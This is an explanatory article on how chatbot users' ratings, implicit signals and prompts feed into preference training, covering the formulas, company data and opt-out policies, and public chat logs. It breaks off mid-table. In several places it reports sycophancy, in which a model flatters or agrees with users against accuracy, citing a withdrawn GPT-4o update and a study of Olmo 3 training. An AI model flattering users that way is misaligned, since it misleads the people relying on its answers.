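# How user interaction patterns enter preference and feedback data for deployed chatbots

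## How are chatbots trained on human judgements, and where do users come in?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Meta AI runs on a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to predict how a passage continues. Further training, guided partly by people's judgements of its replies, teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions. Developers hire most of the people who make these judgements, but users also provide them when they press a thumbs-down, pick one of two replies, rephrase a question that the model misinterpreted, or stop using the chatbot. Developers can use some of this feedback to train the next version, and its effect depends on where in the training process it enters.

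### From text predictor to assistant

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, across a large part of the public internet. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but is a poor assistant. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts such a model with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gives George W. Bush's name, then continues with senators, government deadlines and calendar trivia, much as web pages do. A model with further training answers in two sentences and stops. All training after pretraining is called post-training.

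The classic recipe for post-training comes from OpenAI. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it to turn the text predictor GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked four to nine replies to each of 33,000 prompts from best to worst. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, a second language model that predicts, as a single number, how well a judge would like a given reply to a given prompt. In the last stage, the chatbot generated replies to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the chatbot's weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring replies more probable.

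Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it is, in effect, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible reply to a prompt. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the policy against a reward model built from human judgements. The reward model is necessary because this last stage of training needs far more judgements than people could supply. Through the reward model, one person's rating can also affect replies that nobody rated.

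### Hired judges and users

OpenAI used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. They worked from detailed written instructions, could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room, and noted whether a reply contained made-up facts or harmful advice. Even so, they agreed with each other on the better reply only 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the model had learned mostly the preferences of the contractors and of the researchers who instructed them. They also noted that an annotator reading someone else's prompt may misunderstand what that person wanted.

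Users know what they wanted, but they have no guidelines and no duty to check whether a reply is true, and they choose what to rate and when. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a reward model at Meta from the heart emojis that users of the Meta AI chatbot attach to replies. The model sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, since users seldom send a heart in response to a refusal. An annotator with a safety guideline would have rated those refusals favorably.

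Lambert also reports a concern, which he traces to the InstructGPT researcher John Schulman, that perhaps the person who writes a prompt should not rate the replies. The danger is sycophancy, in which the model agrees with, praises or validates the user even when this is inaccurate or against the user's interests. A hired annotator can judge flattery aimed at somebody else with some detachment, but people who rate a public chatbot's replies are nearly always rating replies addressed to them.

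### The formulas

Write x for a prompt, A and B for two replies to it, and r(x, A) for the reward model's score for reply A. The Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised for paired comparisons, gives the probability that a judge prefers A to B:

P(A beats B | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]))

Here exp is the exponential function. Equal scores give each reply a 50% chance, a one-point lead gives A 73%, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. To fit the reward model, developers adjust its weights until the formula assigns high probability to the judges' recorded choices (technically, they minimise the average of −log P over those choices). Because the probability depends only on the gap between the scores, anything that raises both scores equally, such as a pleasant topic or a judge in a generous mood, cancels out.

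A thumbs-up has no partner to be compared with. For yes/no ratings developers fit a classifier instead:

P(thumbs-up | x, y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(x, y)))

where y is the reply and s(x, y) is the score that the classifier gives it. Let z be 1 if the user pressed thumbs-up and 0 if the user pressed thumbs-down, and let P be the predicted probability of a thumbs-up. The quantity to minimise is then −[z log P + (1 − z) log(1 − P)], which stays near zero when the classifier is confident and right and grows without limit when it is confident and wrong. Nothing cancels here. A bad reply, a dull task and an irritable user can all produce the same 0, and only a large number of examples can separate them.

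The remaining formula concerns the policy. A policy that pursued the reward score alone would drift towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate, and could end up writing ungrammatical text. Developers therefore add a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the policy as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. Write p(y | x) for the probability that the policy gives to reply y, and q(y | x) for the probability under the reference model. Training maximises

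average of r(x, y) − β × KL(p ‖ q)

The average runs over prompts and over the replies that the policy writes to them. KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log[p(y | x) / q(y | x)] over those same replies; it is zero when the two models agree and rises as they part. The developer picks β, a positive number that sets the price of drifting. This objective has an exact solution, which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, set out as

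p(y | x) = q(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of q(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) over all possible replies, so that the probabilities add up to one. In words, each reply keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Real training only approximates this, but the formula is a good guide to the direction and size of the change.

The effect of a bias in the reward depends strongly on β. Suppose, hypothetically, that the reference model gives a frank reply 90% of the time and a flattering one 10% of the time, and that the reward model scores the flattering reply half a point higher. With β at 1, the share of flattering replies rises to about 15%. With β at 0.1, it rises to about 94%. A small bias can therefore dominate a model's behaviour if the penalty is weak and the bias is always in the same direction. Adding the same amount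 to the reward for every reply to a given prompt changes nothing, because Z(x) cancels it out.

### A method for single ratings

Some developers don't use a separate reward model. The best-known alternative, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), adjusts the policy directly on pairs of replies in which one was preferred to the other. Thumbs data contains no such pairs, and Ethayarajh and colleagues designed Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) for this kind of unpaired feedback. They named it after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

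KTO trains on replies that were rated individually. For each reply, it measures how much more probable the policy now makes it than the reference model did, and compares this with the policy's overall drift from the reference model. Training pushes liked replies above that baseline and disliked replies below it. The training objective follows an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends, so a reply already far from the baseline hardly changes the weights. This gives some protection against accidental ratings, because a reply with a thumbs-up that the policy now makes very improbable may be mislabelled, and it has almost no effect on training. However, KTO can also ignore correct labels that are hard to learn from.

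Users do not give positive and negative feedback equally often, so KTO gives the rarer label more weight. Ethayarajh and colleagues removed 90% of the liked replies from a dataset, leaving one for every ten disliked replies, and increased the weight of those that remained. A seven-billion-parameter Llama model trained with KTO on this reduced dataset still outperformed one trained with DPO on the full set of pairs. The data came from research collections of comparisons, which the team had split into single replies. The experiment therefore shows that the yes/no format loses little, but not how well KTO works on ratings from app users, which can depend on their moods and motives.

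### One thumbs-down, from click to weights

Companies train on such clicks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's account of a GPT-4o update that it withdrew within days, states that the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI did not describe how it turned this data into a reward signal, but Han and colleagues described the process for Meta's hearts, and the same process can be used for a thumbs-down.

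When a user presses thumbs-down on a chatbot's draft of a cover letter, the company stores the rating with the surrounding text if its data policy allows. Meta assembled a million examples, each containing up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the reply, and a label of 1 or 0, with a thumbs-down recorded as 0. Users give a heart to only about one reply in a thousand, so the team oversampled hearts until they made up a tenth of the data.

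Next, the classifier, a language model with eight billion parameters, processes the example. Suppose it predicted an 80% chance that the cover letter would get a thumbs-up. The loss is then −log 0.2, or about 1.6, and the correction lowers the score of this reply and similar ones. If it had predicted only a 10% chance, the loss would have been about 0.1 and the correction an eighth as strong, because the size of the correction depends on how far the prediction was from the outcome.

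The chatbot itself changes only at this stage. The policy receives prompts from the company's live traffic and writes four candidate replies to each. The classifier scores them, and the policy learns from the highest-scoring reply, while a KL penalty keeps it close to its starting point. Meta used the classifier alongside two reward models trained on annotators' judgements, one for helpfulness with a weight of 0.7 and one for safety with a weight of 0.3. The user signal had a weight of 0.1 in one version of the chatbot and 0.3 in another. A run took about 10,000 steps and used 256 high-end processors for one to two days.

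The click very slightly changes a scoring rule that then ranks replies to other people's prompts, and the cover letter itself need not come up again. With KTO, the thumbs-down acts more directly, on the policy's own probability for the disliked reply, but there too it is combined with thousands of other ratings.

### Four routes from users to the model

Ratings are one of several ways users can influence training. People who never rate anything may still supply the prompts a model is trained on. All 31,000 prompts in InstructGPT's last training stage came from customers of OpenAI's developer platform. Ouyang and colleagues took at most 200 from any one customer and filtered out personal details. The customers' habits therefore determined which tasks the model got better at, although other people judged which replies were good.

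Users contribute most visibly through explicit feedback. They click thumbs or hearts, and occasionally the chatbot shows them two replies and asks them to choose one. This choice yields a pair that fits the Bradley-Terry formula without conversion. According to Lambert, whether developers train on such preferences or only use them to compare models depends on the application.

Developers also infer judgements from what users do next, which is called implicit feedback. Han and colleagues list whether the user continues the conversation, the tone of the follow-up message, and whether the user comes back the next day. (They count the heart as implicit too, although a user who presses it is judging the reply deliberately.) Every conversation yields signals like these, so they are far more plentiful than hearts. They are also harder to attribute to a specific reply, and Han and colleagues warn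 that signals that are slow, such as whether a user stays with the product, or that have little connection to any particular response can be much harder to model.

The last route uses user data to evaluate models rather than train them. Before a release, OpenAI gives a candidate model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how randomly chosen groups behave when given different versions. It looks at thumbs ratings, choices between side-by-side replies, and patterns of use. Meta found a way to do part of this in advance. Its heart-predicting reward model scored ten successive chatbot versions on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts, and the average scores correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. The team concluded that it could block any version whose score fell, as long as it also checked helpfulness, accuracy and safety by other means.

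On this route, ratings help a company decide which version of the model everybody gets, but they aren't used to adjust the model's weights. Making this choice once only picks a popular model, but making it at every update (OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year) repeatedly selects for whatever scores well on the metric, much as an algorithm does when it keeps the best of four replies.

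### The conversation, the memory and the weights

Correcting a chatbot can improve its later replies in the same conversation, but it does not train the model, because the weights stay the same. The software around the model joins the whole conversation into one text, with markers that show who wrote what, and the model processes that text afresh before each reply. The correction affects those replies because it is part of the text, and it is lost when the user starts a new conversation.

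Developers use the same mechanism when they write a system prompt, a set of instructions placed ahead of the user's first message and usually hidden from the user. A system prompt can change a chatbot's manner for everyone within hours, without any training. OpenAI rewrote the system prompt late on a Sunday night to tone down its GPT-4o update. On Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about another 24 hours.

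Some chatbots have a memory feature that saves notes about a user and inserts them only into that user's later conversations. The notes affect responses by adding text to the model's context, without changing its weights. OpenAI reported that memory had in some cases worsened the effects of sycophancy, though it had no evidence of a broad increase. A chatbot that grows more agreeable to one person over several months may therefore have accumulated more notes about them while its weights stayed the same.

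A change to the weights comes with a new version of the model and affects people who had no part in causing it. This gives a rough way to tell where a behaviour came from. If it disappears in a new chat, it came from the conversation. If it persists across chats on one person's account, it probably came from memory. If unconnected users notice it on the same day, the developer has changed the weights or the system prompt. These mechanisms can also interact. For example, a user may coax a chatbot into flattery over ten messages and then reward it with a heart, and a dataset like Meta's would include both the heart and those ten turns.

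### How much of post-training rests on users?

The developers of the leading chatbots have not published what share of the human judgements used in training comes from users. Even the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models is unknown, as Lambert writes in the September 2026 edition of his book, and the users' share is harder still to determine. The available evidence suggests that it is small.

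Lambert reports that professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular models, at a cost of about one dollar to more than ten per judgement. A language model can judge replies against written principles or a checklist for less than a cent per judgement. A growing part of training uses problems whose answers can be checked automatically. In mathematics a program can compare the model's answer with the known one, and in coding it can run tests, so the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. In the Tülu 3 recipe, which the Allen Institute for AI published in 2024, the stage with checkable answers used about 10,000 prompts, compared with roughly a million preference pairs. DeepSeek centred its recipe for R1, a 2025 reasoning model, on large-scale training on reasoning problems, and used reward models for general preferences only in a final stage that mixed the two. Developers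 have since spent much more computing power on training with checkable answers.

The user signals that companies have disclosed supplemented other training signals. OpenAI described the thumbs data in its GPT-4o update as an additional signal beside a primary one. Meta's weights of 0.1 and 0.3 give the user signal about 9% and 23% of the total weight on rewards. A signal with a small weight can still have a large effect. OpenAI came to believe that the thumbs signal, together with other changes in the same update, had weakened the primary signal that was limiting sycophancy.

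Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data*, a notice from a civil-society project on digital policy, describes the official template, in which providers list their data sources, including user data, and give details of synthetic data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) presents the template as a common minimal baseline.

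Companies were slow to comply. After Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, a commentary from a European think tank, found that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had offered only brief descriptions, with far less detail than the template requires. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) has since followed the required form, covering the types and quantities of training data for the company's current flagship and all later releases in that model's life cycle. A list of sources can show whether user data was included, but a company can complete one without disclosing how much weight it gave a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings relative to one based on annotators' judgements.

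## What do chatbot companies record about users, and what may they train on?

A chatbot company's privacy terms and help pages reveal more about user data than its list of training sources does, because they cover what the company keeps and how users can opt out. But they mostly describe what the company may do with the data, and a company that reserves the right to train on ratings may use very few of them. The clearest confirmations of actual practice have come from engineering posts and research papers.

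### What the interface captures

Messages must reach the company's servers before the chatbot can reply, so the company receives the text of each conversation and any files, photos or voice recordings the user adds. The interface also collects deliberate feedback, such as thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, written comments and choices between two replies shown side by side. It can also log ordinary behaviour, such as asking for a new reply, copying text, editing and resending a prompt, staying for an hour, or coming back the next day. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, last updated in October 2026, lists interaction logs and performance metrics among the data the company collects. Google keeps information about how often someone uses Gemini until that person deletes their Google account.

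Companies openly train on conversation text. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company improves ChatGPT by training it further on users' conversations, unless they opt out. Google trains its models on saved chats. Its reviewers also read a subset of these chats, judge whether the replies were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. Google uses these suggestions to improve later replies, much as OpenAI used its contractors' answers in the first stage of training InstructGPT.

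OpenAI trains on thumbs ratings too. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post on the update it withdrew, describes thumbs feedback as a normal part of teaching its models to follow its guidelines. The company may therefore have used the ratings in some way before that update added a reward signal based on them. Google says it uses feedback to develop its machine-learning technologies. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and the consumer FAQ (2025) from xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, say only that the company may train on feedback.

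Measurement is the confirmed purpose of collecting side-by-side choices and patterns of use. OpenAI lists both among the metrics in its A/B tests but mentions neither as a training signal. Google derives metrics from people's use of Gemini in order to adapt the product to them.

It is still conjecture that these companies train on regenerated replies, copied text or edited prompts. The help pages on training from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI do not mention them. Google's terms allow such training, because they apply the same list of purposes, including improving its AI models, to everything Gemini collects. A developer might want this data because a user who asks for a second reply and then stops has arguably preferred it to the first, and a copied reply looks useful. But people also regenerate replies out of curiosity and copy bad answers to show to friends.

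### Six companies' policies in 2025

The most systematic comparison of these terms is *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study of the policies that covered the consumer chatbots of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2025. The team started with each company's main privacy policy and followed its links, then opened an account with each chatbot to find anything else the company showed users at sign-up or in the settings. This produced 28 documents. The team labelled the relevant passages by hand, using categories drawn mainly from the California Consumer Privacy Act, and a second member checked each person's labels.

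They concluded that all six companies appear to train on consumer chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies did not address the matter, so the team relied on a notice in the Nova chatbot that Amazon might keep users' interactions and use them to improve its AI models. Anthropic still required users to opt in when the team collected its documents, but the team included it because of a change the company announced that August.

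Some companies also used people's activity elsewhere on their platforms. Meta used posts, photos and captions, but not private messages, and Microsoft used Bing search data and people's interactions with its advertisements. Companies differed most in how they treated teenagers. Google trained on their chats only if they opted in, Microsoft excluded signed-in users under 18, and Anthropic did not accept users under 18. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI accepted users from age 13 and described no special treatment for them, so King and colleagues inferred that these companies probably trained on teenagers' chats by default. OpenAI now lets a parent who has linked a teenager's account manage the training setting.

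The study records what companies disclosed in their policies, which is less than what they did. Its table of data sources lists user feedback as a training source for Anthropic and Google, and as unspecified for OpenAI, but OpenAI had described its use of thumbs ratings on its website by the start of May 2025. King and colleagues only used documents that a user could reach from the privacy policy or the chatbot, because they thought people shouldn't have to search any further. A user who read all of those documents could still have missed that ratings were used as a reward signal. The study is also inconsistent in places. For example, the text describes Google as offering no clear way to opt out, while a table lists Google as offering one. Google's current notice includes an opt-out setting.

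### The terms in late 2026

Anthropic made the largest recent change. ABC News' *One Tech Tip* reported that in 2024 Anthropic did not train on users' questions by default, and treated a thumbs-up or thumbs-down as explicit permission to train on that response. Apart from conversations flagged for safety review, its user data therefore came from people who chose to provide it.

In 2025, Anthropic began asking everyone on its Free, Pro and Max plans whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions (*Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*). New users answered at sign-up. Existing users saw a pop-up, and after 8 October 2025 they had to answer it to continue using Claude. Anthropic presented this as giving users a choice, and users did have to make a selection. But the new policy allowed training unless the user disabled the setting, so Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches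 to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, recorded it for the Open Terms Archive as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Later revisions, which Anthropic lists in *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, still let users control the setting.

The steps for the other companies are similar. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* covers the Free, Plus and Pro plans, where training is on by default. The table's entries for Meta are as of May 2025, and those for xAI come from its FAQ of the same month.

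| Company | Training on consumer chats | How to refuse | How long the company keeps chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | On by default | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" under Data controls | No fixed limit for saved chats; up to 30 days for temporary ones |
| Anthropic | User answers at sign-up or in a pop-up | Turn off "Help Improve our AI models" under Privacy | Up to 5 years with training on; 30 days with it off |
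| Google | On by default | Turn off "Keep activity" | 18 months unless the user changes it; 72 hours with the setting off; up to 3 years for reviewed chats |
| xAI | On unless the user opts out | Turn off "Improve the model" under Data controls | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| Meta, from King and colleagues | On by default | No clear route | As long as Meta considers necessary |

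An opt-out does not always apply to older chats. When a user opts out, OpenAI, Google and xAI promise not to train on new conversations. Under Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, turning training off also excludes stored chats from future training runs. Opting out does not undo past training, and Anthropic acknowledges that the data stays in finished models and in runs already under way.

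Training opt-outs also have exceptions for safety and for particular products. OpenAI may train on sessions in Daybreak, its programme for sensitive cybersecurity work, even when the user has turned training off. It also has separate controls for voice conversations and for full environments in its coding tool Codex. Anthropic may use conversations that its safety classifiers flag, for instance to improve its models for detecting harmful content (*How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*). Google may anonymise chats and use the resulting data to improve its services, whatever settings the user chooses.

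People who use a chatbot without an account have fewer options in some places. OpenAI lets them turn off training in the browser, but xAI offers them no opt-out in some regions outside the EU and the UK. Grok users on the social network X have a separate setting that covers both their posts and their exchanges with Grok, according to AARP's opt-out instructions.

European law requires a legal basis for using personal data. Google relies on "legitimate interests" to use Gemini chats to improve its models, a basis that does not require prior consent, though users may object. It does ask for consent before using audio and live video for this purpose. xAI also tells Europeans who object to training to use their settings.

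Company staff or contractors may read some of these chats. xAI allows a limited number of authorised staff to review conversations for purposes that include improving its models. Google advises people not to enter anything they would not want a reviewer to see. Its reviewers may still read chats for safety purposes after a user has turned the activity setting off. King and colleagues cite a Business Insider investigation in which contractors who reviewed chats for Meta said they routinely saw identifying information. The reporters identified at least one person from the material.

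Business customers get different terms from consumers. By default, OpenAI does not train on content from its business, education and healthcare workspaces or from its API, which developers use to build its models into their own software. Anthropic excluded its commercial services from the 2025 change, xAI does not train on business customers' content, and Google has separate terms for business, education and public-sector customers. King and colleagues call this a two-tiered system, in which organisations get privacy by default and consumers have to ask for it, if they can get it at all.

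### What a rating sends after an opt-out

At several companies, clicking the thumbs button can override a user's training opt-out for that conversation. OpenAI says that users who have opted out can still give feedback, and that it may then train on the entire conversation. Feedback about a minor problem, such as a badly formatted table, can therefore make confidential work in the same conversation available for training, even if the user opted out to protect it.

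When a user rates a reply, Anthropic also stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it. Its page lists no exception for users who have turned training off. The company first removes the link to the user's ID, and it does not combine the feedback with the user's other conversations. It leaves out raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user copied it into the chat.

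If a user with activity turned off sends feedback, such as a rating, Google collects the last 24 hours of that person's chats, including chats the user didn't rate, uploads, and data from connected apps. Trained reviewers read this material, and Google can keep it for up to three years.

xAI warns that it may train on feedback from people who have opted out, but its FAQ does not specify how much of the surrounding conversation goes with it. For Meta, King and colleagues found no clear statement on whether it trained on feedback, although its research on hearts did so, with earlier turns of the conversation included.

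Business users can trigger the same transfer. Anthropic applies nearly identical feedback terms to its commercial customers, but lets them turn the feature off. OpenAI says the thumbs-down button appears in its developer platform's testing area only if an account owner has enabled it, and that a member who clicks it can then share the conversation up to that point, including any files.

A reward model can't learn anything from a thumbs-down without the prompt and the reply, so some context is necessary for training. Earlier turns can matter too, for instance when the user set a condition that the chatbot later failed to follow. A full day of other chats is harder to justify as necessary for training. Google says these chats can help it understand the feedback.

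### From log to dataset

Most companies describe the removal of personal details in general terms. OpenAI takes steps to reduce the amount of personal information in its training datasets, and Anthropic uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data. Google disconnects chats from users' accounts before it sends them to outside reviewers. Of the six companies in the Stanford study, only Microsoft listed what it removes from chats before training: names, phone numbers, email and street addresses, device identifiers and sensitive personal data. It also blurs faces in images.

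People describe their jobs, families and illnesses in conversations, so cutting the link to an account does not make a conversation anonymous. King and colleagues add that context can reveal more than a bare fact would, as when someone explains how they acquired an infection. Removing identifiers also has little effect on what a model learns from a rating, because a conversation without the user's name still contains the request, the tone and the thumbs-up.

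Filtering and sampling probably matter more to the model's behaviour, but the consumer terms barely cover either. xAI's FAQ mentions quality filters, but only for the web data it uses in pretraining. The documented examples come from research papers, such as those on InstructGPT and Meta's use of heart reactions. Without details of filtering and sampling, an outsider cannot tell whether one very active user contributes five conversations to a dataset or a thousand.

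Model cards and system cards, which developers publish to describe a model's abilities and risks, could fill the gap. But King and colleagues found that in the United States these documents were optional, had no standard form, and did not have to cover data practices. They expected little more from California's law on training data, which took effect in 2026 and requires only high-level summaries. The entry on thumbs ratings in Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* illustrates the problem, as it reproduces xAI's privacy policy, which lists purposes as broad as "provide, analyze, and maintain our Service".

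### How opt-outs change who is represented

Most people probably leave the training setting at its default. King and colleagues infer this from research on default settings in general, and did not measure how many chatbot users opt out. They also object to the name of OpenAI's switch, "Improve the model for everyone", because it makes opting out look selfish.

People who opt out are unlikely to be a random sample. Those who discuss legal disputes, medical problems or unpublished work have more reason to refuse, so such conversations may be scarcer in the training data than in actual use. Excluding business accounts also removes much professional work. Product design can discourage some people from opting out. Google disconnects Gemini from services such as Gmail and Docs when a user turns activity off, so people who rely on it for their email and documents have a practical reason to stay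 in. Microsoft, quoted by King and colleagues, argues that more diverse conversations help its models serve regional languages and cultures better. If that is right, groups that opt out in large numbers may get a chatbot that suits them less well.

Because of the exception for feedback, opting out reduces a user's influence on some training data more than on others. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users who each have 100 conversations and rate one of them, and 200 of these users opt out. The company may train on all 80,000 conversations from the other 800 users, but only on the 200 rated conversations from those who opted out. The users who opted out then account for about 0.25% of the conversations available for training and 20% of the ratings. In this example, opting out almost eliminates their influence on which prompts the model is trained on but doesn't change their influence on a reward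 model trained on the ratings.

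## Whose prompts and ratings reach the training data?

Even among people who leave training switched on, those who write most of the prompts may not be the ones who rate the replies. For example, someone might chat all day and never rate a reply.

### What a prompt does in training

Reinforcement learning maximises the average reward over a set of prompts, so a kind of request that makes up 40% of the set has 40% of the weight in that average. The tasks, languages and writing styles in the set therefore determine where the policy gets direct training. If most of the prompts are English coding questions, the policy may still get better at consoling someone in Portuguese, but only to the extent that what it learns from those questions transfers.

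Training compares the policy's replies to the same prompt, so a polite, curt or hostile prompt is not itself rewarded or penalised. Suppose two replies to a hostile message score 1 and 2, and two replies to a friendly message score 4 and 5. All else being equal, training pushes just as hard towards the higher-scoring reply in both cases, because only the gap between the scores matters. If the higher-scoring reply to the hostile message is an apology, the policy learns to apologise to hostile users.

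When the Allen Institute for AI trained its open model Olmo 3, the training software discarded any prompt for which all of the policy's attempts earned the same reward, because equal rewards provide no basis for correcting the policy. It then drew new prompts until the batch was full (*Olmo 3*, 2025). This filter removes prompts the policy always succeeds at or always fails, though the ones it fails can become useful later if it starts to succeed at them sometimes.

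### The prompts developers have used

The customers who supplied InstructGPT's prompts were a narrow group. Ouyang and colleagues took the prompts from the Playground, a web page where people try OpenAI's models by hand, and left out traffic from customers' finished products. Playground users saw a recurring notice that their data could be used to train later models. Over 96% of the dataset was in English. Contractors classified 45.6% of the customers' prompts as requests to generate text, 12.4% as open questions, 11.2% as brainstorming and 8.4% as chat. They also had instructions to skip prompts whose purpose was very unclear, so badly expressed requests were less likely to be judged.

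For comparison, the team also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of academic language tasks. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's replies to those of the FLAN and T0 models 78% and 79% of the time, respectively. Academic collections favour tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering, but those two types made up only about 18% of what customers asked for. InstructGPT had also gone through RLHF, which inflates the margin, but the FLAN and T0 models still won fewer than 30% of the time against a version that had only imitated contractors' answers. The test prompts also came from OpenAI's customers, so the result shows the value of training on the kind of request that a model will later receive.

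Research groups without customers take prompts from public logs. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes an Allen Institute recipe that drew on WildChat, a log of conversations with a free chatbot built on OpenAI's models. The preference data included about 28,000 WildChat prompts for the 8-billion-parameter model and about 111,000 for the 70-billion-parameter model. The team tried adding and removing sources of prompts and kept the mix with the best average score on its development tests. Olmo 3, the successor to Tulu 3, used 302,406 WildChat prompts for supervised fine-tuning and 30,248 for preference training.

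The people who wrote these prompts did not choose which replies were preferred. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) points out that both recipes relied on other models for this. Tulu 3 used GPT-4o as the judge. For nearly half of its pairs, Olmo 3 used no judge and treated a large model's reply as better than a tiny model's.

### How much does the choice of prompts matter?

Changing the prompts changes the model, though not always in the expected direction. When the Olmo 3 team added more coding prompts, scores on coding tests fell. When it ran reinforcement learning only on prompts with precise instructions, the model followed such instructions better, but its scores for general chat dropped. A mixture that also covered maths, code and ordinary chat avoided this trade-off. The chat prompts in that mixture had their own reward, given by a language model acting as judge, so the reward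 changed as well as the range of prompts.

Most comparisons have a similar problem. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) can't separate the effect of the prompts from the effect of the replies, because the public preference collections it compares differ in both. It trained one starting model, the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2, separately on each collection. The model's score on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science questions, was 55.3 before this training, 52.5 after training on a collection of coding preferences, and 56.5 after training on the general collection UltraFeedback.

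Training can also change behaviour on subjects that hardly occur in the prompts. *How Language Models Learn Taste* tracked which sauce the smaller Olmo 3 model chose at each stage of training. It chose pesto 5% of the time after pretraining, 27% after supervised fine-tuning and 67% after preference training, while ketchup fell from 72% to 6%. Its brand preferences also changed, but a search of 260,000 preference pairs found only three requests for brand advice in which the winning reply named the model's favoured brand. The search could not rule out indirect associations elsewhere in the data.

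The same stage of Olmo 3's training more than doubled how often the smaller model agreed with users sycophantically, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). The rate was lower when the team trained only on pairs judged by a GPT model than when it trained only on pairs contrasting a large model with a tiny one. No user had rewarded the model for flattery, and the result depended on how the developers constructed the pairs. This fits the view that the model learns from the comparison between replies, with the prompt as context.

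InstructGPT also learned to follow some instructions in other languages and to answer questions about code, although its training data contained few examples of either. A model may therefore still work for a group whose prompts are missing from the data, but how well it works depends on what carries over from other people's requests, and nobody has checked it against the group's own requests.

### WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M

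Much public research on real chatbot use rests on two logs, and what each contains depends partly on how its users were recruited. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) put two chatbots on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and paid for users' access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Users needed no account. In return for free use, they had to agree to data collection and then confirm separately that the team could publish their conversations.

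WildChat's first full release covers April 2023 to the end of April 2024 and contains just over a million conversations from 204,736 IP addresses. The United States accounts for 21.6% of it, Russia for 15.6% and China for 10%, and 53% of the turns are in English. In Zhao and colleagues' sample of English conversations, 61.9% of opening prompts asked for help with writing, including creative writing, and only 6.7% concerned code. They had expected many coding questions because they believed that most users had links to the IT community, and they noted that people had shared the chatbot's address on Reddit.

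Anonymity probably attracted people with requests they would not make under their own names. At least one of two automated detectors flagged 10.5% of user turns as toxic, and most of the turns that OpenAI's detector flagged were sexual.

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations collected between April and August 2023 from a site run by university researchers, where people could try 25 models for free. The team says it kept visitors interested by publishing leaderboards of popular models, and describes most users as hobbyists and researchers who wanted to test the latest models. The site collected some votes, but the dataset doesn't include them. Coding and software were the most common topics in a sample of English conversations, though the team suspected that scripts had submitted some of the near-identical prompts in bulk.

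The two logs therefore capture different activities. According to Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, people used the LMSYS site mainly to evaluate models and WildChat for everyday tasks. LMSYS conversations were shorter and had more edge cases and ill-defined tasks, and their prompts scored lower on a quality rubric. In both logs, prompts whose replies earned praise were slightly more toxic than average. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) found that LMSYS users tended to put adversarial and explicit prompts early in a conversation, as testers might. The contrast between the logs has limits, since the LMSYS site also let people chat with a single model, and nearly half of its conversations were with the default model, Vicuna-13B.

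The subject matter also differs in smaller ways. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for browsing the logs, found a cluster of WildChat conversations about writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney and a cluster of LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations about chemistry.

### Compared with ordinary ChatGPT use

The best point of comparison is *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), in which Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used language models to classify one message from each of about 1.1 million randomly selected consumer conversations. The sample excluded business plans, logged-out users, users who gave their age as under 18, deleted chats and everyone who had opted out of training. It therefore represents the conversations OpenAI could train on better than it represents all use of ChatGPT.

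| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M | ChatGPT sample |
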